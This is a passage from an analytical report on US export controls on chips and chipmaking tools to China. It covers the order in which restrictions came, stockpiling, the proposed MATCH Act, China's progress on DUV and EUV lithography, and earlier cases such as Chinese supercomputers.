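Huawei would probably have survived being cut off all at once, even though ZTE came to a standstill within weeks. Huawei had more money and more of its own designs than ZTE, and Beijing would hardly have let it fail. Its customers would have suffered too, but Washington could have protected them without giving Huawei more time, by licensing the maintenance of old networks while barring TSMC from making new phone chips for the company.

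CSIS argues that half measures on chipmaking equipment bring nearly all the drawbacks of a tough policy and few of the benefits. The argument also fits Huawei's first year on the Entity List well. Chinese companies took the listing as proof that they could lose American supplies, while Huawei kept receiving its most important chips.

The case for a sudden cutoff is weaker if the aim was to delay Chinese chipmaking. Just under three years passed between TSMC's last shipments and the Kirin 9000S. If Huawei had turned to SMIC in May 2019 and the work had taken equally long, the chip would have appeared in the spring of 2022, more than a year before it did. The work would probably have taken longer, since SMIC had less experience in 2019 and Huawei would have had less money. But the push toward domestic production would have started sooner, and a ban on Huawei alone would have left SMIC free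 to buy American machines.

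## Did the United States restrict chips and chipmaking tools in the wrong order?

One criticism of American policy is that it restricted chips and chipmaking tools in the wrong order. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, but SMIC could buy most American machines until October 2022. Denying a country chips gives its own chip factories customers, so a government that wants to hold those factories back should block sales of machines to them first, or at least at the same time.

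### What closed, and when

The first thing Washington cut off was a chipmaking tool, so the chronology is messier than the criticism suggests. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In July 2019, according to Reuters reporting that CSIS cites, American officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a license to sell EUV equipment to SMIC.

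| Date | What closed | What stayed on sale |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | EUV machines | Nearly all other chipmaking machines |
| December 2020 | Items that SMIC could use only for chips at 10 nm and below | Machines that can make both older and newer chips |
| October 2022 | The best AI chips, American tools for advanced chips, American parts for Chinese toolmakers | Slightly weaker AI chips, Dutch and Japanese tools |
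| 2023 | Those weaker AI chips, some Dutch and Japanese tools | Many tools for older chips, and much of the servicing |
| 2024 | More Dutch tools; in December, the fast memory that AI chips need, and sales to 140 more companies | Many allied tools, parts and repairs |

The restrictions the United States placed on SMIC in December 2020 covered items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and few machines fit that description. Much of the equipment used to deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer of a chip works for both older and newer chips. So does the previous generation of lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. SMIC could buy DUV machines for its older products and use them for the 7 nm chips that later went into Huawei's phones.

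The United States blocked the most advanced chipmaking machine three years before it blocked AI chips, and it restricted AI chips and American tools on the same day, so it didn't simply restrict chips first. The order is easier to criticize for the other equipment a factory needs. Chinese chipmakers kept buying Dutch and Japanese machines for most of a year after Chinese data centers lost access to the best AI chips, and they still buy many of them.

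### Why Washington left the sliding scale

For decades before 2022, the United States let China buy chipmaking equipment up to a limit that rose as the best machines improved. This kept Chinese toolmakers short of orders, but each rise in the limit also let Chinese factories make better chips. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. For technologies such as advanced chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible". CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* links the change to China's rapid progress in chips and to Beijing's policy of making civilian technology companies support the military.

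The October 2022 rules replaced the moving limit with a fixed one by restricting American tools for making processors at 16 nm and below. If the old policy had kept China exactly two generations behind, its limit would have moved from 10 nm to 7 nm when the best factories moved from 5 nm to 3 nm. The new limit doesn't move, so the gap widens with each generation. Chinese chipmakers that could once expect to buy a better machine by waiting a few years now have to find someone in China who can build one.

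Washington unintentionally kept AI chips on something like a sliding scale for another year. Nvidia sold China chips that fell just below the 2022 limits. BIS concluded that they were nearly as good as the restricted chips for training AI models, and restricted them too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained R1 on one of them, the H800, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025).

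### Buying ahead of the next rule

The October 2022 rules gave Chinese AI companies a reason to want Chinese chips, and the factories that could make those chips needed more machines. American officials also said they would update the controls every year. From the current list, Chinese buyers could guess that the next one would cover machines just short of the limit and non-American versions of equipment that American companies could no longer sell them.

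Chinese toolmakers supplied only 10% to 15% of the equipment that chip factories in China bought in 2023, according to CSIS. The three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, had been growing faster in China than elsewhere every year since 2016, and ASML's sales grew faster there too.

That growth began before the controls, and China was building a lot of chip factories anyway, so the sales figures alone don't prove stockpiling. The toolmakers' remarks are better evidence, and they are more believable because executives rarely volunteer that future sales will disappoint. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall because customers were struggling to "digest" the machines and spare parts they had bought early. A month later a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese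 customers. In his CSIS study, Gregory Allen infers that many of the machines were still waiting for installation.

Stockpiling helped Chinese chipmakers, but it may have hurt Chinese toolmakers. In data Allen collected, research spending at the eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast before the controls and somewhat more slowly after 2021. One explanation he offers is that the rush for foreign machines temporarily took orders away from domestic suppliers. If so, selling machines while threatening to stop made China better at producing chips but slowed its progress toward building its own machines.

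Allen's other explanation better supports the complaint that the restrictions came in the wrong order. The controls of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese chipmakers want domestic machines, but Chinese toolmakers could still buy American parts and hire American experts to help build them. Washington didn't cut off that help until October 2022. For the United States, this was about the worst possible order, because Chinese toolmakers had four years of extra demand before they faced any extra difficulty. Allen says his data can't show which explanation is right.

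### American machines from Singapore and Malaysia

Early American tool controls mostly applied to goods leaving the United States, and American toolmakers have factories in other countries. In 2020 an analyst asked Rick Wallace, chief executive of the toolmaker KLA, how a new rule would affect sales to China. He said it would affect the tools KLA made in California. KLA also made tools in Israel and Singapore.

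CSIS compared the three American toolmakers' sales in China with US exports of chipmaking machines to China. The sales were 1.6 times the exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. That means the share of the machines they sold in China that shipped from the United States fell from roughly 62% to 32%. KLA and Applied Materials have committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest factory in Malaysia.

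Some of this would have happened without controls. The ratio had already risen from 1.1 to 1.5 between 2016 and 2020, and most of the customers are in Asia. But people in the industry told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way around the rules. To that extent, the controls moved factory work out of the United States without keeping the machines from China. Washington could have avoided this by applying the Foreign Direct Product Rule broadly from the start, which would have left companies with little to gain from moving.

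Chinese customers have since begun requiring foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

### Could Washington have started with the tools?

Stopping EUV sales in 2019 required cooperation from one government and affected one company. A wider ban on tools would have covered many kinds of machines and required Japan's cooperation as well. If the United States had acted alone, Chinese buyers could have switched to Tokyo Electron or another foreign supplier for many of the tools they lost.

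The allies' laws were also poorly suited to restricting chip technology. Most allied governments control goods that appear on internationally agreed lists, which exist mainly to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Many have no equivalent of the US Entity List or Foreign Direct Product Rule. But Allen and Goldston conclude that allies generally have the power to restrict advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so a lack of legal authority can't fully explain why they held back.

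Washington held talks with its allies earlier in 2022, failed to get an agreement, and went ahead alone in October. American officials admitted at the time that the controls would become less effective if other countries didn't join. Defenders of the decision, whose case CSIS sets out, reply that longer talks would have given Beijing time to respond and to divide the allies. Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls in 2023, which is a fairly good argument for acting first. But acting first also gave Chinese buyers warning that Dutch and Japanese rules would probably follow.

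A second defense, which seems weaker, is that a broad ban on tools in 2019 would have alarmed Beijing three years sooner. The ZTE ban had already alarmed Beijing, and YMTC was replacing its American suppliers by 2019. A ban on tools would have frightened more companies, but it would also have denied them the machines they went on to buy.

### Allen's case against half measures

Allen complained that half measures on chipmaking tools do nearly as much harm as a strict policy and achieve far less. The harms he lists are that American companies move production abroad, foreign competitors take their sales, and China invests in replacements. All of these can happen just because people expect a stricter rule later, whereas the benefits come only from machines that China fails to get.

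The movement of American production overseas supports his argument well, since companies were responding directly to a gap in the rules. His point about Chinese investment is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because he also thinks that no change in American policy would persuade Beijing to stop replacing foreign tools, and he suggests that Chinese interest in doing so was already close to its maximum by 2022. If that is right, the partial controls of 2022 and 2023 can't have added much to that interest. His point about investment fits the years from 2018 to 2020 better, when American actions clearly changed Chinese plans.

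Allen's argument against half measures is persuasive about controls that companies can get around, but not about controls that are merely narrow. The EUV ban covered one kind of machine and left the rest on sale, yet it worked, as the lag in Huawei's phone chips suggests, because there was only one supplier and its government cooperated. The 2020 restrictions on SMIC were a worse kind of half measure, because SMIC could get around them by buying a machine for one purpose and using it for another.

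His argument also leaves open whether a government should start restricting trade. A government that has already frightened its rival may as well complete the restrictions, but one that hasn't could conclude from the same reasoning that it should leave trade alone.

### The MATCH Act

Two large gaps in the restrictions remain in late 2026. ASML can still sell China some immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV machine, and foreign engineers still service many of the machines already there. Chinese toolmakers can also still get some parts from allied countries. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over foreign chipmaking machines containing any American chip, including any chip made with American equipment. Even so, American restrictions on chipmaking equipment remain stronger than the allies'.

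Many of the rules also depend on who the buyer is or what a factory makes. In the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts calls the rules a "patchwork" that Beijing gets around through front companies.

Ricketts is the lead sponsor of the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill meant to close these gaps. It would block sales to China of any chipmaking machine or component unless China can already make enough of it to meet 75% of demand, at a quality that would satisfy a chipmaker elsewhere as much as the market leader's product. The bill would cover all immersion DUV machines and exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China.

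The bill would also cut off parts to Chinese toolmakers and end servicing for Huawei, SMIC, YMTC and other Chinese companies making advanced chips. Servicing includes training, software updates and remote troubleshooting. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar controls, after which Washington would impose its own on their companies' exports. Washington could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if it reported what it was doing to prevent stockpiling. Chinese buyers would therefore have five to eight months' notice, on top of the time since senators introduced the bill in April 2026.

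The MATCH Act is close to the opposite of the sliding scale, under which China could buy machines better than its own. The bill would mostly limit China to buying the kinds of machine it already makes well, so Chinese toolmakers would face no foreign competition in the products where they are weakest. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines, as Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, made a similar argument in 2021, when he predicted that export controls would lead China to make everything itself within 15 years. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. And anyone who cares mainly about the next 15 years would find little reason in Wennink's forecast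 to oppose controls.

Supporters of the bill emphasize servicing. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that DUV machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them, so Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete within a few years. If so, a stockpile is much less useful than it looks. But YMTC has survived without American servicing since 2022, which is a reason to doubt this argument. Lithography machines may be harder to keep running than the American equipment YMTC uses, but a chipmaker that expects to lose its repair engineers can learn from them while they are still there.

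The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on April 22 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). In November, members of Congress were negotiating to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament he would ask Washington not to enforce it if it passed (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). Germany, France and three other countries backed the Dutch at a meeting of European trade ministers (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego then said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

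The Siberian pipeline dispute left U.S. allies less willing to agree to later controls. The same could happen with the Netherlands, which has tightened its own controls several times since 2023.

### Three possible orders

A government can restrict components, tools or finished chips first. The choice affects the substitution time, the number of years a rival needs to replace the denied import with its own product of similar quality. It also affects how many suppliers have to cooperate and how soon the rival notices. The entries below are rough judgments.

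| | Components first | Tools first | Chips first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution time | Very long for the hardest parts, such as lithography lenses; short for many others | Long for lithography, shorter for some other tools | Shorter, if the rival can still buy good machines |
| Suppliers | Very few for the hardest parts, many for the rest | One for EUV, a handful of large companies for most other tools | One dominant designer and one main manufacturer, but many resellers |
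| Visibility | Low outside the toolmaking industry | High among chipmakers | High everywhere, because AI companies feel it at once |

Starting with components would probably do the least to encourage substitutes. Chinese chipmakers could keep buying from ASML and Applied Materials, so they would have little reason to help domestic toolmakers, which would be short of parts. But this would barely limit how many chips China makes in the next few years. It would also be hard to enforce, because many parts have ordinary industrial uses.

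Restricting tools first limits China's future chip factories. Chinese AI companies can still buy from Nvidia, so those factories are short of customers as well as machines. But China can also get as many AI chips as it can pay for until Washington restricts those too.

Restricting chips first limits China's AI companies immediately, and the United States can enforce most of the restriction alone, since Nvidia is American and the Foreign Direct Product Rule applies to TSMC. But this order also gives Chinese chip factories customers they could not have won from Nvidia, which is a much bigger problem if those factories can still buy chipmaking tools.

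If the United States had planned in 2019 to ban AI chips in 2022, it should have spent those three years getting its allies to restrict tools and components. Few officials had such a plan. By October 2022, anyone worried about AI in the next few years had good reason not to wait for the allies, and it made sense to start by restricting American chips, tools and components on the same day.

The later stockpiling gave China many more machines, but it hasn't ended the shortage of advanced chips. SMIC's best process depends partly on foreign equipment from before 2022. The three years between the EUV ban and the October 2022 rules may therefore have done more to help China make its most advanced chips than the next year, which the United States spent waiting for Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar rules.

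## Have controls brought Chinese lithography forward?

Lithography is a good place to look for backfire, because China has never been able to buy the best machines, ASML's EUV systems. Beijing also published lithography targets in 2015, before the controls began, so the results can be compared with those targets. Chinese chipmakers are now testing a domestic immersion DUV machine, which arrived later than planned. China also has an EUV prototype, but it had not made a working chip when journalists revealed it in December 2025.

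### How light prints a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. To print one layer, a lithography machine shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, and lenses shrink the image onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer. The width of the finest line is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the masks and chemicals, and for dense lines it cannot go below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light and put a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). The water raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. With k at 0.28, the finest line is about 40 nm wide.

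A 7 nm-class chip needs lines of roughly 15 to 20 nm, so one exposure is not enough. A chipmaker can print every other line with one mask and the lines between them with a second. It can also print a line, coat its sides with a thin film and remove the line, which leaves two thinner ones. Doing that twice turns one line into four. Huawei has filed patents on this fourfold version, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

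SMIC makes its 7 nm-class chips by repeated patterning on ASML machines. Each extra step takes up machine time and creates another chance to misalign the pattern, so fewer chips work. The problem is worst for large chips. Suppose 70% of phone chips work and defects fall at random. An AI chip six times as large would be free of defects only about 12% of the time (0.7 to the sixth power). Designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip, so real yields are higher. Still, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* predicts that low yields will make SMIC's N+3 process unsuitable for data center chips.

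*EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, also doubts that low-yield multiple patterning can last as a business. Zeiss profits from EUV, but his point is plausible. Profitability may matter less to Beijing, which can pay for chips that no commercial buyer would want at their true cost.

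### Why EUV is so much harder

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so one exposure can print lines about 13 nm wide. But almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

To make EUV light, a powerful laser hits 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second. Each drop becomes plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off the light. Even very good mirrors absorb about 30% of it at each reflection, so less than 3% is left after ten. With a weak source, exposures therefore take longer and the machine processes fewer wafers per hour.

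The mirrors take months to make. The stage that carries the wafer has to place it to within a nanometer, and in ASML's newest machines the stage checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* All of these parts have to work together for long periods. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001 and shipped its first sample machines in 2006, but its customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019.

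### The immersion machines in 2026

A prototype shows that a machine can work, but news reports on Chinese lithography often treat one as a product. After a machine is delivered, the chipmaker has to qualify it by running wafers through it for months to see whether its speed, alignment and yield hold up. Volume production comes later, when the toolmaker can build many machines that perform alike.

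Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was the main Chinese lithography company for two decades. Its best machine in regular production is a 90 nm-class model without immersion. SMEE announced a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023, but no factory had put it into service by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. SMEE says customers are in the last stage of validating it.

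Yuliangsheng, a company founded in Shanghai in 2022 and affiliated with the toolmaker SiCarrier, has overtaken SMEE. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine and aimed to use it on production lines from 2027. The newspaper compared the machine to a model that ASML introduced in 2008. The bank UBS puts Chinese lithography as a whole at about ASML's 2004 level, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative*.

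In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. A day later Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Her source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

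Later reports conflict. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said on July 30 that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, while Potkin had said deliveries were still to come. In September, the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would build 12 by the end of the year. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) notes that the reports name different producers. The two companies share an address and engineers, so the two counts may well include some of the same machines.

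ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. Five machines is about 4% of that, and 20 would be about 15%. Calling this "mass production" exaggerates its scale, and SMIC still relies on ASML machines for its actual output.

| Project | Stage by late 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Yuliangsheng and Aishengna immersion DUV | Early deliveries and testing by chipmakers | Regular chip production, planned from 2027 |
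| SMEE immersion DUV | Customer validation, according to SMEE | Regular use in a factory |
| Shenzhen EUV machine | Prototype that makes light | Working chips, by 2028 or 2030 |
| Langdao Silex EUV source | Prototype of one component | Much more power, and a machine to put it in |

### An EUV machine that makes light

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed the Shenzhen prototype. A government team that included former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. It had produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

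The optics are its main weakness, because the team could not get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. In October 2026 Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no date, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

That month Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company founded in 2024, showed a prototype EUV light source. The company claims more than 15 watts of output, over 100 hours of continuous operation and 90% Chinese parts. ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026), and its production sources now deliver about 600 watts, roughly 40 times the output Langdao claims. Langdao uses a 1,000-watt laser. If output rose in proportion to laser power, it would need a laser of about 40,000 watts to match ASML, and it would have to handle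 far more heat and tin debris.

Langdao's product page describes the model as a low-power source, and EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) could not confirm that it was the one on display. The company is working on a stronger version, and a group in Harbin has already reached about 100 watts with a different method, so China can do better than 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts Langdao's source three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. The source is also only one component of a lithography machine, as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes.

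Korean specialists cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) are more pessimistic about the complete machine, and doubt that China can build a viable one within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, suspects that Chinese announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. That possible motive makes the announcements weaker evidence that the controls backfired.

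### Late against the 2015 roadmap

In September 2015 Beijing published a technical roadmap to accompany its industrial plan, Made in China 2025. CSIS lists three targets for lithography:

- Chinese suppliers were to provide half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020.
- China was to produce immersion DUV machines before 2025.
- China was to produce EUV machines before 2030.

If the July 2026 reports are right, immersion production started about a year and a half late, and the machines still had to pass their customers' tests. China will probably also miss the government's 2028 goal of making working chips with an EUV prototype. ASML needed 13 years to get from its first sample machines to commercial chips. China can probably move faster because it knows that EUV works and roughly how, but even if it took half as long from its 2025 prototype, it would not reach commercial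 chips until the early 2030s.

China did not beat the lithography plan it wrote when it could still buy from ASML. This counts against the strong claim that the controls gave China machines years before it would otherwise have had them. If the controls had done so, China might have been expected to beat that plan.

But the missed deadline doesn't show whether the controls sped up or delayed China's immersion machines, because official targets are not forecasts. Governments often set them high to make ministries and companies try harder. If China would have begun making the machines in 2029 with open supply, the controls brought them forward by three years, even though they were still late against the roadmap. If it would have begun in 2025, the controls delayed them.

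The research firm Bernstein judged in 2024, however, that China would probably beat the roadmap's targets for chip design and manufacturing, though it might miss those for equipment and materials. The planners could evidently set targets that Chinese companies could meet, so the missed lithography target carries somewhat more weight.

Chinese lithography was also in trouble before most of the controls. SMEE had been selling 90 nm machines but had few customers. Even in 2025, Chinese suppliers provided only 18% of the lithography equipment that Chinese chip factories bought, most of it for older chips and for packaging. The difficulty of the technology probably explains much of the delay, so the missed deadline is not good evidence that the controls slowed China either.

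Chinese suppliers have done better in other kinds of equipment than in lithography. Their share of all chipmaking equipment bought in China rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, above Beijing's goal of 30%. In etching and deposition it passed 40%. Lithography came last, even though EUV was the first machine China lost access to. If stricter denial reliably produced faster substitution, lithography should have led. This comparison has the same weakness as the roadmap, because lithography machines are also the hardest to copy.

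### Ahead of the analysts

News coverage in 2026 often gave the opposite impression, that China was early. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the start of production with the AI Futures Project's forecast, made a month earlier, that commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines would arrive in the mid-2030s. Five machines in testing don't disprove that forecast, since commercial scale means far more machines. Reuters also said that the Shenzhen prototype might put China years ahead of analysts' expectations.

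Even if China turns out to be early by those standards, that would not show that the controls were responsible. The forecasters already knew about the controls when they made their predictions. They may have underestimated Chinese engineers or the number of secondhand parts for sale.

### What changed after the controls

The better evidence that controls sped up Chinese lithography is about who was willing to use a Chinese machine. SMEE had state support for years, but its customers could buy from ASML or Nikon and mostly did. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that a client's SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in the factory.

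Chinese chipmakers now accept losses they once avoided. According to Nikkei Asia, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have kept trying various kinds of domestic equipment despite significant drops in yield. Chipmakers also help Chinese toolmakers catch up by giving them data and settings from the chipmakers' foreign machines. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers adding capacity have had to get at least half the equipment for it from domestic suppliers.

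The Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan argues that the controls push Chinese factories to work with domestic lithography suppliers, which gain experience and improve. He also says that a prototype is useless without someone to organize thousands of vendors and customers, and that Huawei now does this for DUV (Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*).

The dates fit Lin's account. Beijing's recruitment drive for chip experts abroad began in 2019, the year the Netherlands blocked SMIC's EUV machine. Yuliangsheng was founded in 2022 and Aishengna in 2023. But founding dates can understate the age of the effort, because some of the groundwork is older. TMTPost's *厚度决定速度* attributes Langdao's quick progress to the long line of work behind it rather than to sudden genius, and the company grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University.

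China lost access to EUV machines but not to all immersion machines. Its chipmakers bought €8.92 billion of equipment from ASML in 2024, making China ASML's largest market, and they could still buy some immersion models in 2026. They have helped Yuliangsheng mainly because they fear a future ban. Any acceleration in DUV therefore came largely from the threat of a ban. Chinese engineers still had new Dutch machines to compare with their own, much as YMTC had American ones.

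### Engineers, old parts and state money

People with knowledge of the Shenzhen project told Reuters it would have been nearly impossible to reverse-engineer ASML's technology without the company's former staff. The project recruited recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, some of whom worked under false names. Signing bonuses in the national recruitment drive started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Lin Nan, who led light source technology at ASML, now runs a team in Shanghai that filed eight EUV patents in 18 months.

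China could have hired many of these people even if there had been no export controls, and the controls on machines did little to stop it. The ban on EUV machines probably made Beijing willing to pay more and to organize the effort in secret. But the new hires had no complete EUV machine in China to study, which must have slowed their work. Their knowledge is also limited to particular parts of the machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that most of the people who worked on the light source don't know how the optics work.

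The team filled some of the gaps with parts from older ASML machines and secondhand markets, sometimes using intermediary companies to hide the buyer. It also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild lithography components while cameras film their desks, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. Like the Soviet acquisitions during the Cold War, these purchases reduce the pressure on domestic suppliers to make equivalents, though here engineers are at least studying the parts to copy them.

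Yuliangsheng's immersion machine reportedly uses Zeiss lenses, though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources say such lenses can turn up on the secondary market in China. A company might find enough of them there for a few test machines, but probably not for 20 identical ones a year. Many other critical parts come from Japan. According to Tom's Hardware, late deliveries from suppliers have already limited 2026 output to about five machines. New controls on components could reduce it further.

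Huawei is funding replacements through its investment arm, which has backed Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a maker of precision optics, and RSLaser, which makes DUV light sources. The state is paying for much more. Aishengna started with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) in registered capital from state-owned shareholders, and the third national chip fund gives priority to the lithography supply chain.

Money alone had not been enough for SMEE. Lin Burn-Jeng, a lithography expert who used to work at TSMC, says that a toolmaker also needs accumulated experience and support from chipmakers. Beijing could have subsidized lithography without controls, but it would have struggled to persuade SMIC to risk its output on an unproven machine when a reliable one was for sale.

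For that reason, fear of further controls probably did bring China's immersion machine forward, perhaps by a few years. The evidence is too weak for a firmer estimate. The effect on EUV is harder to judge. Three people with knowledge of the subject told Reuters that export restrictions had for years slowed China's progress toward self-sufficiency in chips. But they were describing the whole industry, and may have had in mind lost access to parts and machines more than added effort.

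If ASML had been free to sell EUV machines to China, few people there would have spent billions copying one, so a Chinese EUV prototype might not exist yet. But SMIC would have had its first EUV machine around 2019 and could have been making chips with it for years. Instead, China is unlikely to make chips with EUV before 2028, and probably not in large numbers until the 2030s.

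## Do rivals build substitutes anyway?

One way to estimate how fast China would have moved without the controls is to look at industries where it could always buy what it wanted. Another is to check, in well-known cases where a domestic product followed a ban, whether work on the product began before the ban.

### Solar cells and electric cars

Solar manufacturers process silicon wafers with machines that resemble simpler versions of chipmaking tools. The United States put no export controls on those machines, and Chinese companies came to dominate production of both solar cells and the equipment for making them. In a CSIS study, Gregory Allen notes that the Chinese toolmaker Naura is a domestic leader in equipment for both solar cells and chips. Chinese solar equipment leads the world while Chinese chip equipment is far behind, and Allen thinks the main reason is that chip equipment is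 much harder to make.

Feith lists solar among the industries that China built without comparable American restrictions. Chipmaking tools are not on the list, but they were also sold fairly openly before 2018, and Chinese companies made little headway in producing their own. Substitution can therefore be very fast or very slow under open trade.

In electric cars, a foreign company, Tesla, helped China's industry develop. Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and formed close partnerships with local suppliers, including the battery maker CATL. Allen quotes a Chinese state newspaper, which said in November 2024 that more than 95% of the parts at Tesla's Shanghai factory were local and that over 60 suppliers had joined Tesla's global supply chain. Those suppliers now also sell to Tesla's competitors. According to the New York Times, most of Tesla's early Chinese employees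 have gone to work for Chinese rivals.

Tesla probably improved the Chinese industry by bringing large orders, high standards and training, but it didn't create it. CATL was already one of the world's largest battery makers when Tesla arrived. Foreign toolmakers gave Chinese chip factories similar help before October 2022. People in the industry told CSIS that, besides the usual training and repairs, toolmakers sometimes did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. Buyers learn much less from a finished product than from this kind of help.

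### The supercomputers of 2016 and 2017

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a license to supply processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied, and the department denied the application, The Register (2015) reported. The following February, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) named the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three supercomputing centers. NUDT had used American chips to build two supercomputers that BIS linked to nuclear weapons work.

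Sixteen months later, China had the world's new fastest computer, the Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors. It ran almost three times as fast as the previous leader, NUDT's Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors. This looks like a clear case of a ban backfiring.

But a different team built TaihuLight. Its ShenWei processors came from the Jiangnan institute in Wuxi, which had been developing them since at least 2006, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016). An earlier ShenWei chip powered a smaller supercomputer in 2011. Scientific Computing World reported that the plans for the new machine and its Chinese chip were public by July 2015. That was five months after the listing, which is too little time to design a 260-core processor. Feldman concluded in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (2016) that the ban probably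 did not affect the timing.

Washington had not yet put the Wuxi team on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) first listed the institute in June 2019, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added the Wuxi supercomputing center two years later. But the institute belonged to the Chinese military, so the 2007 rule on military end users may already have made some American goods hard for it to get.

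The ban did affect Tianhe-2. NUDT had planned to upgrade it with Intel's next accelerator, a chip that takes over the heaviest calculations, and to pass 100 petaflops in 2016, according to TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year*. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) Instead NUDT built its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) reported that the upgrade was only about a quarter complete in September 2017.

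The Chinese accelerator had a peak speed of about 2.5 teraflops, more than twice that of the Intel part it replaced (Feldman 2017, *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*). The Intel part that NUDT had wanted ran at roughly 3 teraflops, so NUDT got about four fifths of that performance, a year or more late. It kept Intel's chips as the main processors.

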